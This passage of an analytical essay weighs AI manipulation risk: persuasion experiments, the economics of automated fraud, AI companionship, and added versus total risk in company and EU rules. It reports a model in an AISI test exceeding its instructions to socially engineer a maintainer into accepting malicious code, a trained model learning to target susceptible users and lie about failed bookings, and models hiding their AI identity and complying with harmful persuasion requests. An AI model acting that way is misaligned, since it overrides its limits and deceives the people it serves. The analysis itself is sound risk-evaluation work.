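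The simulated participants drew out at least twice as many manipulative replies as real ones, which Akbulut and colleagues attribute to differences in how the two behave in a conversation. The explicit instructions raised the rate about threefold with both, though, so the simulation roughly reproduced the relative increase but not the absolute rates. It may be good enough to show that a new model manipulates more readily than an old one, but not how often it would do so with the public. These figures concern only propensity. A simulated person's change of opinion is even weaker evidence, since the Shanghai AI Laboratory's experiments showed how much it depends on the target's training.

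FAR.AI's test, described in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, avoids that last problem by not measuring whether the target changes its mind. A simulated user only keeps the conversation going, while a third model judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade. The 600 topics range from the claim that cake is better than pie to one that the user should abduct people for ransom. The harmless topics act as a kind of control. If a model argues for cake but not for kidnapping, it is refusing because of the subject, not because it can't follow the instructions.

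Such a test can reveal failures that other safety checks miss. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro report, outside testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and found few overtly harmful replies. FAR.AI then found that the model complied with almost every request to persuade someone of something plainly harmful. Both results can be true because a model may refuse to help with a crime but still comply when asked to persuade someone else to commit one.

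A model's willingness to persuade also changes easily. Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade on about 90% of the plainly harmful topics when set to reason briefly, but on only about 25% when set to reason at length. GPT-4o originally refused 10% to 40% of such requests, but almost none after light retraining. A low score therefore describes a model as its developer released it, and gives little assurance about what someone could make it do by retraining it.

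These tests can show that a safeguard has failed without a trivial-bot baseline, because a model should not try to recruit terrorists even if it is bad at it.

| Test | Target | Comparator | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro | 10,101 people in three countries | One-sided flip cards | Odds ratios from 0.73 to 4.76 |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro release test | 610 people in the UK | Flashcards; Gemini 2.5 Pro | Better than flashcards on most measures; no significant gain over the older model |
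| OpenAI, GPT-4o voice | More than 3,800 people in the US | Human recordings and conversations | 78% and 65% of the human effect |
| OpenAI, ChangeMyView | Human raters | Replies by Reddit users | Models rated more persuasive 80% to 90% of the time |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Opus | 3,832 people across all conditions | Arguments by paid writers | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, MakeMePay | GPT-4o playing a victim | Other OpenAI models | GPT-4.5 obtained payments most often |
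| FAR.AI, willingness to persuade | Simulated user | Other models; harmless topics | Gemini 3 Pro tried on almost all plainly harmful topics; GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on almost none |

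## How cost, reach and vulnerability change the risk

Developers' tests start with someone who is already reading or talking. A real manipulator first has to find people, get them to answer and pay for the time spent on them. A language model can make these steps cheaper, so even a model that is no more persuasive than a human fraudster or a good script may still add a lot of harm.

### From one conversation to expected harm

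A simple equation brings these steps together:

expected added harm = people contacted × share who engage × added effect × harm per case − harm displaced

The added effect here is the model's effect compared with no contact, because many of the people a cheap system reaches would otherwise have heard from nobody. Scripts and human persuaders are accounted for in the last term, harm displaced, which is the harm that manipulators would have caused by older means and no longer cause. An evaluator who measured the added effect against a human persuader and then also subtracted the displaced harm would subtract the human's share twice.

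In this invented example, a gang pays staff to write to 1,000 strangers. Of these, 20% reply, and 5% of those each send $2,000 that they would otherwise have kept. The gang then replaces its staff with a model that is equally persuasive and writes to a hundred times as many people.

| | Human staff | Model, same engagement | Model, low engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
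| Share who engage | 20% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Added effect among them | 5 pp | 5 pp | 5 pp |
| Victims | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Total loss | $20,000 | $2,000,000 | $20,000 |
| Loss displaced | | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Added harm | | $1,980,000 | $0 |

The staff and the model would score the same on a test of persuasiveness. But the model adds almost $2 million of harm if people engage with it as readily as before, and none if the engagement rate falls by the same factor as contacts rise.

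The true result probably lies between the two. People learn to ignore messages that arrive too often, and spam filters start to block them, so engagement will probably fall somewhat. If it fell to 2%, the model would still add $180,000. If the gang keeps its staff and sets them to work on other people, the model displaces none of the harm they cause.

The equation suits fraud because each victim's loss adds to the total. It suits elections less well, since 10,000 changed votes may decide a close election or make no difference to a safe one. The number of people reached matters in both cases, and the essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* criticises persuasion research for focusing on the effect per person.

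Cost limits the number of contacts. Hackenburg and colleagues describe a shortage of human workers as the historical bottleneck for scams and disinformation. In their contest a conversation lasted about 14 minutes, so each one cost £2.80 even with volunteers paid £12 an hour, and about £33 with canvassers. An American estimate from 2025 put the running cost of a somewhat shorter conversation with a model at five cents.

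A model's low running cost gives it little advantage over a script, which also costs almost nothing to run. A model extends a manipulator's reach further than a script does only when the work requires something scripts do badly. One example is long correspondence, which in Herley's account makes most replies to scam emails unprofitable. Another is writing in many languages, which otherwise requires a new script for each.

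### What it costs to win one voter

The five-cent figure comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, by Zhongren Chen and colleagues at Yale University. They also estimated the cost of getting people to talk to a chatbot. In their first experiment, 5,198 Americans watched a three-minute video in favour of cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants, chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the policy, or watched an unrelated video. The persuasive video and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 percentage points. About five weeks later, each effect had shrunk to about 5 points.

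A lasting effect of 5 points means one persuaded voter for every 20 people who take part, so each persuaded voter costs 20 times as much as a conversation. Chen and colleagues recruited people in three ways and compared the results with the price of a video advert on YouTube.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advert | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
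| Chatbot, advert on Meta's social networks | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, the same with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper than the video advert, but the ranking depends on the effects assumed for each. People have to watch a video in an experiment but may look away on YouTube. The researchers therefore asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the video's effect would survive outside the experiment. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, for the advert and assumed the chatbot would keep 100% of its effect.

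With the median answer, the advert would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot also kept only 14%, it would cost at least $340. An advert that kept just over 2% would match the cheapest chatbot. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect. They also counted anyone who typed a single statement as having had a full conversation, although the typical participant in their experiments typed about four. Their method is useful, but their estimate is weak evidence that chatbots are cheaper.

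The engagement figures are firmer because the researchers observed them. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert with the reward, 73 (0.9%) typed two or more statements to the chatbot. If the chatbot has a 5-point effect, it persuades about 4.4 voters per 10,000 people who see the advert. The YouTube video persuades 5 per 10,000 even on the pessimistic assumption. The researchers had credited the chatbot with a hundred times the video's effect per participant, but low engagement cancelled all of that advantage.

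The survey panel avoids this problem by paying people to talk, but it had only about 110,000 active users in the United States. Persuading 5% of them would yield 5,500 votes. Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a much greater threat to democracy than existing campaign methods, but that this could change as models improved and people became easier to reach. Models have since become more persuasive. Doubling the effect per conversation would halve the cost per voter, but it would not reach the 99% who never start a conversation.

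### Whether laboratory results carry over

By late 2026, models were out-persuading professionals in experiments, but there was little sign of a comparable effect outside them. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) rates AI's overall persuasiveness between that of a median person and that of a median professional. This is lower than the experiments alone would suggest, because Linch gives more weight to the apparent rarity of AI persuasion in the world. Linch also notes that the donation experiment involved only fractions of a pound.

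*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the strongest case for a gap, using the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending and lost badly. If the adverts had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

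The election result is weaker evidence against the experiments than it seems. An AI-generated advert is a one-way message, and the experiments found their largest effects in conversation. The election also has no comparison group. Republicans might have done even worse without the adverts, and a poll error of four points could easily hide an effect of half a point.

Tadepalli's evidence on chatbots is more relevant. A few campaigns used them to exchange text messages with voters, and one reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. Nobody seems to have compared this with the response to texts from human volunteers, so it is unclear whether voters were avoiding AI or campaigns in general. A response rate too low for a campaign that needs a large share of the electorate can still be enough for a criminal who needs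 a few people. In the invented fraud above, a 1.7% response would produce 85 victims, compared with the 10 found by the human staff.

Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have agreed to pay attention and probably don't hold their views very strongly. Tadepalli is right about attention, but the evidence on the strength of people's views is mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models' lead over human persuaders was larger among people who were initially more opposed (8.7 points) than among those initially more in favour (3.7 points). This doesn't settle the question, because someone can disagree with a policy without caring much about it.

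Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also treats attention as the main obstacle. He accepts that models persuade people cheaply, citing the published version of Chen and colleagues' estimate of $48 to $75 per voter. But he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says it is harder to get people's attention and to change views they already hold.

One reply to the sceptics is that successful covert influence is hard to detect. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models, in which none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread. The report covers only operations that OpenAI caught, which used 2024 models, and an operation that passed for ordinary conversation might never be reported.

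In one well-known case, researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that OpenAI had used for its own tests. According to Linch, the accounts changed minds at a rate that put them in the 98th percentile of the forum's users, whereas OpenAI's raters had put GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th. The accounts' invented identities included a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The case suggests that laboratory tests can understate how persuasive a model is when it is free to lie about who it is. It provides little evidence about whether a model can get people's attention, because people go to that forum to have their views challenged.

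Hidden use may explain why nobody noticed small operations, but a method strong enough to swing national elections should leave some trace in the results, even if nobody can identify who used it.

Slow adoption is another possible explanation. The contest with experts became public in June 2026, five months before the midterms, when campaigns were still spending their money on adverts. Criminals seem to have moved faster, since the scam compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied were already using ChatGPT. The attention problem may also be temporary. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics. Anyone who could change how such a chatbot discusses a subject would not need to recruit people to talk to it. Tadepalli considers outsiders who send messages and explicitly leaves aside an AI that controls a platform.

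The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, collected examples of actual misuse in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (December 2026). State-linked groups have reportedly used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies. Extremist groups have used it to expand recruitment, and influence operations have used it to produce material quickly in many languages. In one of AISI's own tests, a model working on a cyber security challenge went beyond its instructions and used social engineering to try to get an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code.

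AISI adds that such examples don't show how effective the influence is. They do show that reach is sometimes unimportant. Persuading one person who maintains widely used software could do enormous harm, so the model's skill compared with a human con artist matters far more than the number of people it contacts. Extremist recruitment is closer to the fraud example, because a tiny response from a large audience may be enough.

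### Small groups of susceptible people

As the savings example showed, an average effect can hide a small group in serious danger. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the models' lead over human persuaders was fairly even across groups. It was significant in 45 of 49 groups defined by traits such as age and politics, and slightly larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4). But results for groups this broad would not reveal a small minority with an unusual weakness.

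Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how a model could learn to find such a minority. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, on approval from simulated users, much as a company might train a chatbot on customers' thumbs-up ratings. In one setting, the model played a therapist. Some users gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged their harmful habits, such as drug use, while the rest rewarded sound advice.

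Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It learned to treat the two kinds of user differently because doing so received the most approval, although nobody had instructed it to manipulate anyone. The result held when the background information did not directly describe these users as gullible.

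Standard tests did not detect the change: after training in which 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored the same as the original on benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Adding safety training data improved some benchmark scores but did not remove the harmful behaviour. In a different setting, with a booking assistant, the researchers used another model to filter out harmful conversations. The assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but began to talk users out of travelling.

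The researchers simulated these users and wrote the susceptibility into them. The experiment therefore shows that a training method can produce this behavior, but doesn't measure how many real people a current chatbot treats this way. It also used a much weaker model than those of 2026. A model can learn the behavior if a small group of users rewards bad advice and there is some clue to who belongs to that group. Both conditions seem likely to exist among real customers.

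A crude scam email also selects gullible people, but by putting everyone else off. The trained model picks them out during the conversation and keeps its other users satisfied, so those users have nothing to report.

An experiment on ordinary volunteers would be unlikely to detect the kind of targeting Williams and colleagues describe. Suppose a model makes 2% of people 50 percentage points more likely to accept a harmful suggestion and has no effect on the rest. The average acceptance rate rises by 1 point. If 18% of people would accept the suggestion anyway, detecting that rise reliably would take about 24,000 volunteers per group. Yet among a million users, the same effect would harm 10,000 people. Evaluators could detect it with far fewer volunteers by recruiting people who are likely to be susceptible, but that raises ethical problems.

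### Weeks of conversation

Short tests also miss influence that builds up over time. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on AISI's research, Gausen says that the length of an interaction, the user and the context make influence harder to measure than coding skill. AISI has studied interaction length through AI companionship, in which people treat a chatbot as a friend or confidant.

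In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) created five versions of an open model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They did this by adding or subtracting fixed amounts of a "steering vector", a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

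At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points. But attachment, as measured by sadness at the end of conversations, increased over the month with every version, and faster with the warm ones. People who had talked to a warm version also expressed about 6 points more interest in future AI companionship.

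A test with a single conversation would have missed much of this. After the single conversation in the second trial, the warm versions had no detectable effect on interest in future companionship or on belief that AI is conscious, although four weeks of conversation raised both. The odds that people chose to say goodbye to the model were also about twice as high after a month as after one conversation. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials, so the comparison between them is weaker than the comparisons within each.

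For 23% of the people in the main trial, attachment grew while enjoyment fell, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependency. On its own, this share means little, because ratings that merely fluctuate would put some people in the same category. The difference between the versions is more informative. The researchers express it as the number needed to harm, which is how many people must be exposed for one more person to be affected:

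number needed to harm = 1 / (rate with exposure − rate without it)

The number needed to harm was 23 for warm versions compared with cold ones, a difference of about 4 percentage points. It was 11, or about 9 points, for people who discussed emotional subjects with a warm version compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one. These effects would be modest in a persuasion experiment, but a third of the participants had already used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, so getting people to engage is much less of an obstacle here than it is for a political campaign. If a million people used warm versions instead of cold ones, a number needed to harm of 23 would mean about 43,000 additional cases.

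It is uncertain how much harm each case involves. After four weeks, people who used a warm version of the model had neither better nor worse emotional or social health than those who used a cold one. Participants who discussed emotional subjects ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but no worse than people who had talked to the model only once, so the difference looks more like a missed benefit than harm.

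Other studies disagree about well-being, partly because they use different comparisons. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which a companion relieved loneliness better than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as well as talking with a human stranger. It also cites a six-week study in which students given a companion designed for well-being fared better than students without one. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion app Character.AI for about a year and linked sustained companionship to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. Only 439 of its 1,182 participants completed the second survey, which the researchers corrected for. But participants were not randomly assigned, so it is hard to rule out that people already withdrawing from others turned to the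 app.

A companion could also use the trust it has built to ask for something. Kirk and colleagues' closest measure of this is self-reported reliance, which includes acting on the model's advice. It was about 3 points higher with the warm versions, a small difference. The week-long romance scam experiment by Gressel and colleagues ended with a request, but no group received it on the first day, so the experiment can't show how much the week of conversation contributed.

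## Whether safety decisions should rest on added or total risk

The equation for expected added harm ends by subtracting the harm that manipulators would have caused by older means. Without that subtraction, it gives the total risk, which includes harm that would have happened anyway. Whether a company releases a model can depend on which of the two it uses. In one version of the invented fraud, the gang used a model to take $20,000 from ten people. The total harm was $20,000, but the added harm was zero because the gang's staff would have taken as much without the model.

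### The case for added risk

The most careful argument for added risk comes from a dispute over open models, which anyone can download and run. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) traced much of the disagreement to people not stating what they were comparing the models with. An open model can give accurate information about dangerous viruses, for example, but so can the internet. Testing the model alone will show a danger, even though the model may add nothing to what a web search provides.

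They propose six steps for analysing any kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already occurs without the model.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds harm, given the existing risk and defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the new harm.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

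Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies against these steps and found six incomplete. They judged those six insufficient on their own to show that open models add risk, but didn't call them wrong.

The steps don't always favour release. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, but a lot in making sexual images of real people without their consent. Such judgements can go out of date quickly. By August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, there was preliminary evidence that one of the company's upcoming models might reach its "Critical" threshold for cyber attacks. That model is not open, but the 2024 finding of low added risk clearly needed rechecking.

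### Automated romance fraud, step by step

The same steps work for closed models and for manipulation. Gressel and colleagues' research on scam compounds provides much of what those steps require for romance fraud.

Criminal groups in Southeast Asia send text messages to strangers, build trust over weeks or months, and then steer them towards fake cryptocurrency investments. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected sites.

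Scams already cause enormous harm. In four years, criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through accounts linked to scams, and the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of the perpetrators. In one scam division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on finding targets and winning their trust. Insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than access to an AI model, but those interviews ended in 2025 and the price of access was falling.

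Scammers move their targets to encrypted apps, where social media companies can't detect the scam. Police can still raid the compounds where scammers work, but a gang that replaced its workers with software would have little need for a compound. Automation could therefore add harm by making police raids less effective, and no persuasion experiment would measure that effect.

**Evidence of added harm.** In the week-long experiment, the AI got more participants to install an app than the human partners did. But participants had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the experiment didn't test whether a model could keep a stranger interested at the start, when many real targets drop out. Insiders also said that gangs leave the final stage, taking the money, to senior specialists. If the specialists' time limits the number of victims, a model that is better at building trust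 will add less harm than the experiment suggests.

**Ease of defence.** AI companies' current filters are little help. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 invented conversations of each kind through three filters. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of the tax scams but correctly detected none of the romance scams, because the messages were friendly. A model told to hide that it was an AI also did so, even when someone asked directly. Gressel and colleagues propose tools that follow a whole conversation and look for sudden intimacy followed by talk of money, but they did not test any.

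It is unclear what should count as the existing risk. The scam compounds already use ChatGPT, so compared with the risk they pose now, a new model adds only what it does better than their current tools. It adds much more when the comparison is with gangs that have no language models. Kapoor and colleagues allow either comparison, as long as the analyst states which one is used.

The evidence makes a considerable added risk plausible, but there is too little of it to estimate the size of that risk. It includes no comparison of the full cost of an automated conversation with the cost of one held by a human worker, and no test that begins with a stranger who is free to ignore the message.

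Even a good estimate of added risk would not settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't be used to weigh a model's benefits against its added risk. One unusual possible benefit in this case is that automation might reduce the demand for forced labour, since many of the workers it would replace are themselves victims of trafficking.

### When a script would have done the same wrong

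Suppose a companion app makes a lonely customer feel guilty about logging off, and a fixed sentence would have kept him online just as long. The model's added effect is zero, but the app has still manipulated him, which El-Sayed and colleagues would call a process harm.

Subtracting the baseline can also leave no system responsible for a harm that occurred. If a script and a model would each have deceived the same woman, neither adds any harm relative to the other, even though one of them did deceive her.

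Defenders of added risk can reply that they are predicting whether withholding a model would spare anyone harm, not assigning blame. This is a good reply when a criminal misuses a model, because a victim gains nothing if the criminal switches to an equally effective script. But it is a poor reply when the developer's own product manipulates its customers, because the developer can stop the manipulation and isn't excused by the fact that a cruder product would have worked equally well.

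### Small increases that accumulate

Added risk also depends on the baseline a developer chooses. In the savings example, a script persuaded 18% of people to sign up. Suppose a developer compares each new model with the previous one and allows an increase of up to 3 percentage points.

| Release | Sign-up rate | Increase over the previous step | Increase over the original script |
|---|---|---|---|
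| First | 20% | 2 pp | 2 pp |
| Second | 22% | 2 pp | 4 pp |
| Third | 24% | 2 pp | 6 pp |
| Fourth | 26% | 2 pp | 8 pp |
| Fifth | 28% | 2 pp | 10 pp |

All five releases pass, but together they add 10 points. Larger experiments wouldn't prevent this, because the rule would allow the same increase even if every measurement were exact. Several companies could together produce the same increase if each compared its new model with a rival's latest.

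A baseline tied to a fixed date prevents this. If the developer compared every model with the script, the second release would already exceed the limit. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) uses a fixed date for biological and chemical weapons, where one risk level covers models that give novices meaningful help relative to a "baseline of tools available in 2021". The framework sets no levels for harmful manipulation and calls its approach to that risk "exploratory". Google's comparison with a world without generative AI has much the same effect as a fixed date.

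Evaluators should keep the baseline tools constant rather than the baseline score, and test the old script again on each new group of volunteers. Otherwise, they could mistake a difference between the groups for a change in the model.

A more serious drawback of a fixed baseline is that it overstates what withholding one model can achieve. Once four of the models in the table are in use, withholding the fifth prevents an increase of 2 points, not 10. A developer needs the 2-point figure to see what withholding the new model would change, and the 10-point figure to judge whether the total increase across the series is too large. If it is, the developer may have to add safeguards to its older models as well.

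### People who are already easy to manipulate

A model that persuades 24% of people adds 6 percentage points over a script that persuades 18%, but 22 points over a script that persuades 2%. The model's added effect therefore makes it look less dangerous when people are easier to manipulate. That seems backwards, since those people may need stricter safeguards.

One reply is that people need protection from every persuader. A bank that delays large transfers to new accounts can stop fraud by a script, a human or a language model, whereas restricting the model doesn't stop the other two. This is a strong argument for general protections, but it overlooks how many people each persuader can reach.

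Suppose a model is exactly as persuasive as the script but lets a gang talk to 10,000 more people, none of whom would otherwise have lost money. The gang gains 200 victims if 2% of them yield and 1,800 if 18% do. The model is no more persuasive than the script in either case, but the added harm is nine times as large in the second. High susceptibility is therefore a reason for stricter limits on cheap mass contact, even for someone who cares only about added risk.

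### What European rules compare

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI outright. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from a German regulator, the ban on harmful manipulation applies when four conditions hold together:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys "subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
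3. The objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The ban's conditions contain no exception for harm that a script would also have caused, so a high baseline is no defence. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate. Article 5 also prohibits the harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, and the Bundesnetzagentur says one of the aims is to protect those most susceptible to manipulation. But the ban covers only AI systems, so a scam script that a person wrote line by line may fall outside it and come under other laws, such as those against fraud.

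The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code covering the most advanced models, combines added and total risk. Its definition of harmful manipulation concerns the "strategic distortion" of what people do or believe, whether the target is a large part of the public or a few people who make high-stakes decisions, and includes "significantly enhancing" the capability to persuade. "Enhancing" implies a comparison, but the definition doesn't specify a baseline. Providers must report how their models' scores compare with human baselines "where applicable", but the code doesn't require a comparison with a simple program.

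The code requires providers to consider more than the latest increase when deciding whether to accept a risk. They must show that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable with a safety margin. For harmful manipulation, they must also define measurable levels of risk, including at least one the model has not reached. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of its framework under the code, but it contains no such levels for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing beforehand. Monitoring can show how people use a model, but not what the same people would have done with a script instead.

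The code relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The provider then doesn't need an independent external evaluation of that risk. To qualify, the new model must meet three main conditions:

- It creates no materially different way for the harm to occur.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, although the provider may disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that don't materially raise the risk.
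- No other known difference between the models would materially raise the risk.

This arrangement could allow small increases in risk to accumulate if providers kept moving to newer reference models. A model can serve as a reference if it was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025, or if it has since passed a full risk assessment. In both cases, the provider must know enough about the model and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. A provider that keeps the same reference model has a fixed baseline, but before switching to a newer one it must judge that model against its general criteria for acceptable risk, which limits the accumulation. The European Commission's text doesn't specify whether a model that skipped some checks because it was "similarly safe" can later become a reference itself.

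Lightweight benchmarks are also a weak safeguard against manipulation. A benchmark of general ability could easily miss a change like the one in the 2025 *Science* study, where the later of two GPT-4o versions was clearly more persuasive.

On security, the code relies entirely on added risk. It exempts a provider from its anti-theft requirements if anyone can download a more capable model than the provider's. This makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing a model weaker than a free one.

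### When a rival releases a dangerous model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already relies on added risk, since it tracks only dangers that are "net new". Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI added that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

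The exception applies the logic of added risk to models that rivals have released. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model may prevent little harm. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. The danger is that the least careful developer will set the standard for everyone else. OpenAI promises to remain more protective than its rival, but it could still lower its safeguards almost to the rival's level. If other companies had the same clause, each could lower its safeguards almost to the level of the least careful developer.

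OpenAI's check on overall risk could prevent this, depending on the baseline date, which the published clause doesn't name. If OpenAI compared risk with its level just after the rival's release, almost any relaxation would look harmless. Using a fixed earlier date would also count the risk the rival added.

The clause has never covered persuasion, because OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in the same revision that introduced the clause. The clause may also change, since OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

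### Which decisions need which measure

Added risk suits decisions about what a restriction would prevent, while total risk suits decisions about how to treat or protect people.

| Decision | Measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold a model that others might misuse | Added risk, with a limit based on a fixed date | Withholding prevents only the harm that other tools would not cause |
| Rank threats for a developer's safety team | Added risk | A common fraud may change little when a new model appears |
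| Design a chatbot or companion app | Total risk | The company controls how its own product treats people |
| Protect consumers | Total risk | A victim loses the same amount to a script as to a model |

Added risk is harder to measure than total risk because it requires testing a good comparator as well as the model. If a developer treats missing evidence as evidence of no added risk, it can avoid restrictions by never testing a comparator such as a simple script. OpenAI has sometimes been more cautious, treating a model as having crossed a danger threshold because it couldn't rule that out. A similar rule for manipulation would give developers a reason to run the missing comparisons.

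A company may need to measure both added and total risk for the same model. To decide whether to let anyone download it, the company has to estimate the added risk, meaning what fraudsters would gain over the tools they already have. It can use total risk, without that comparison, when deciding whether its own companion app may use guilt to stop people from leaving.
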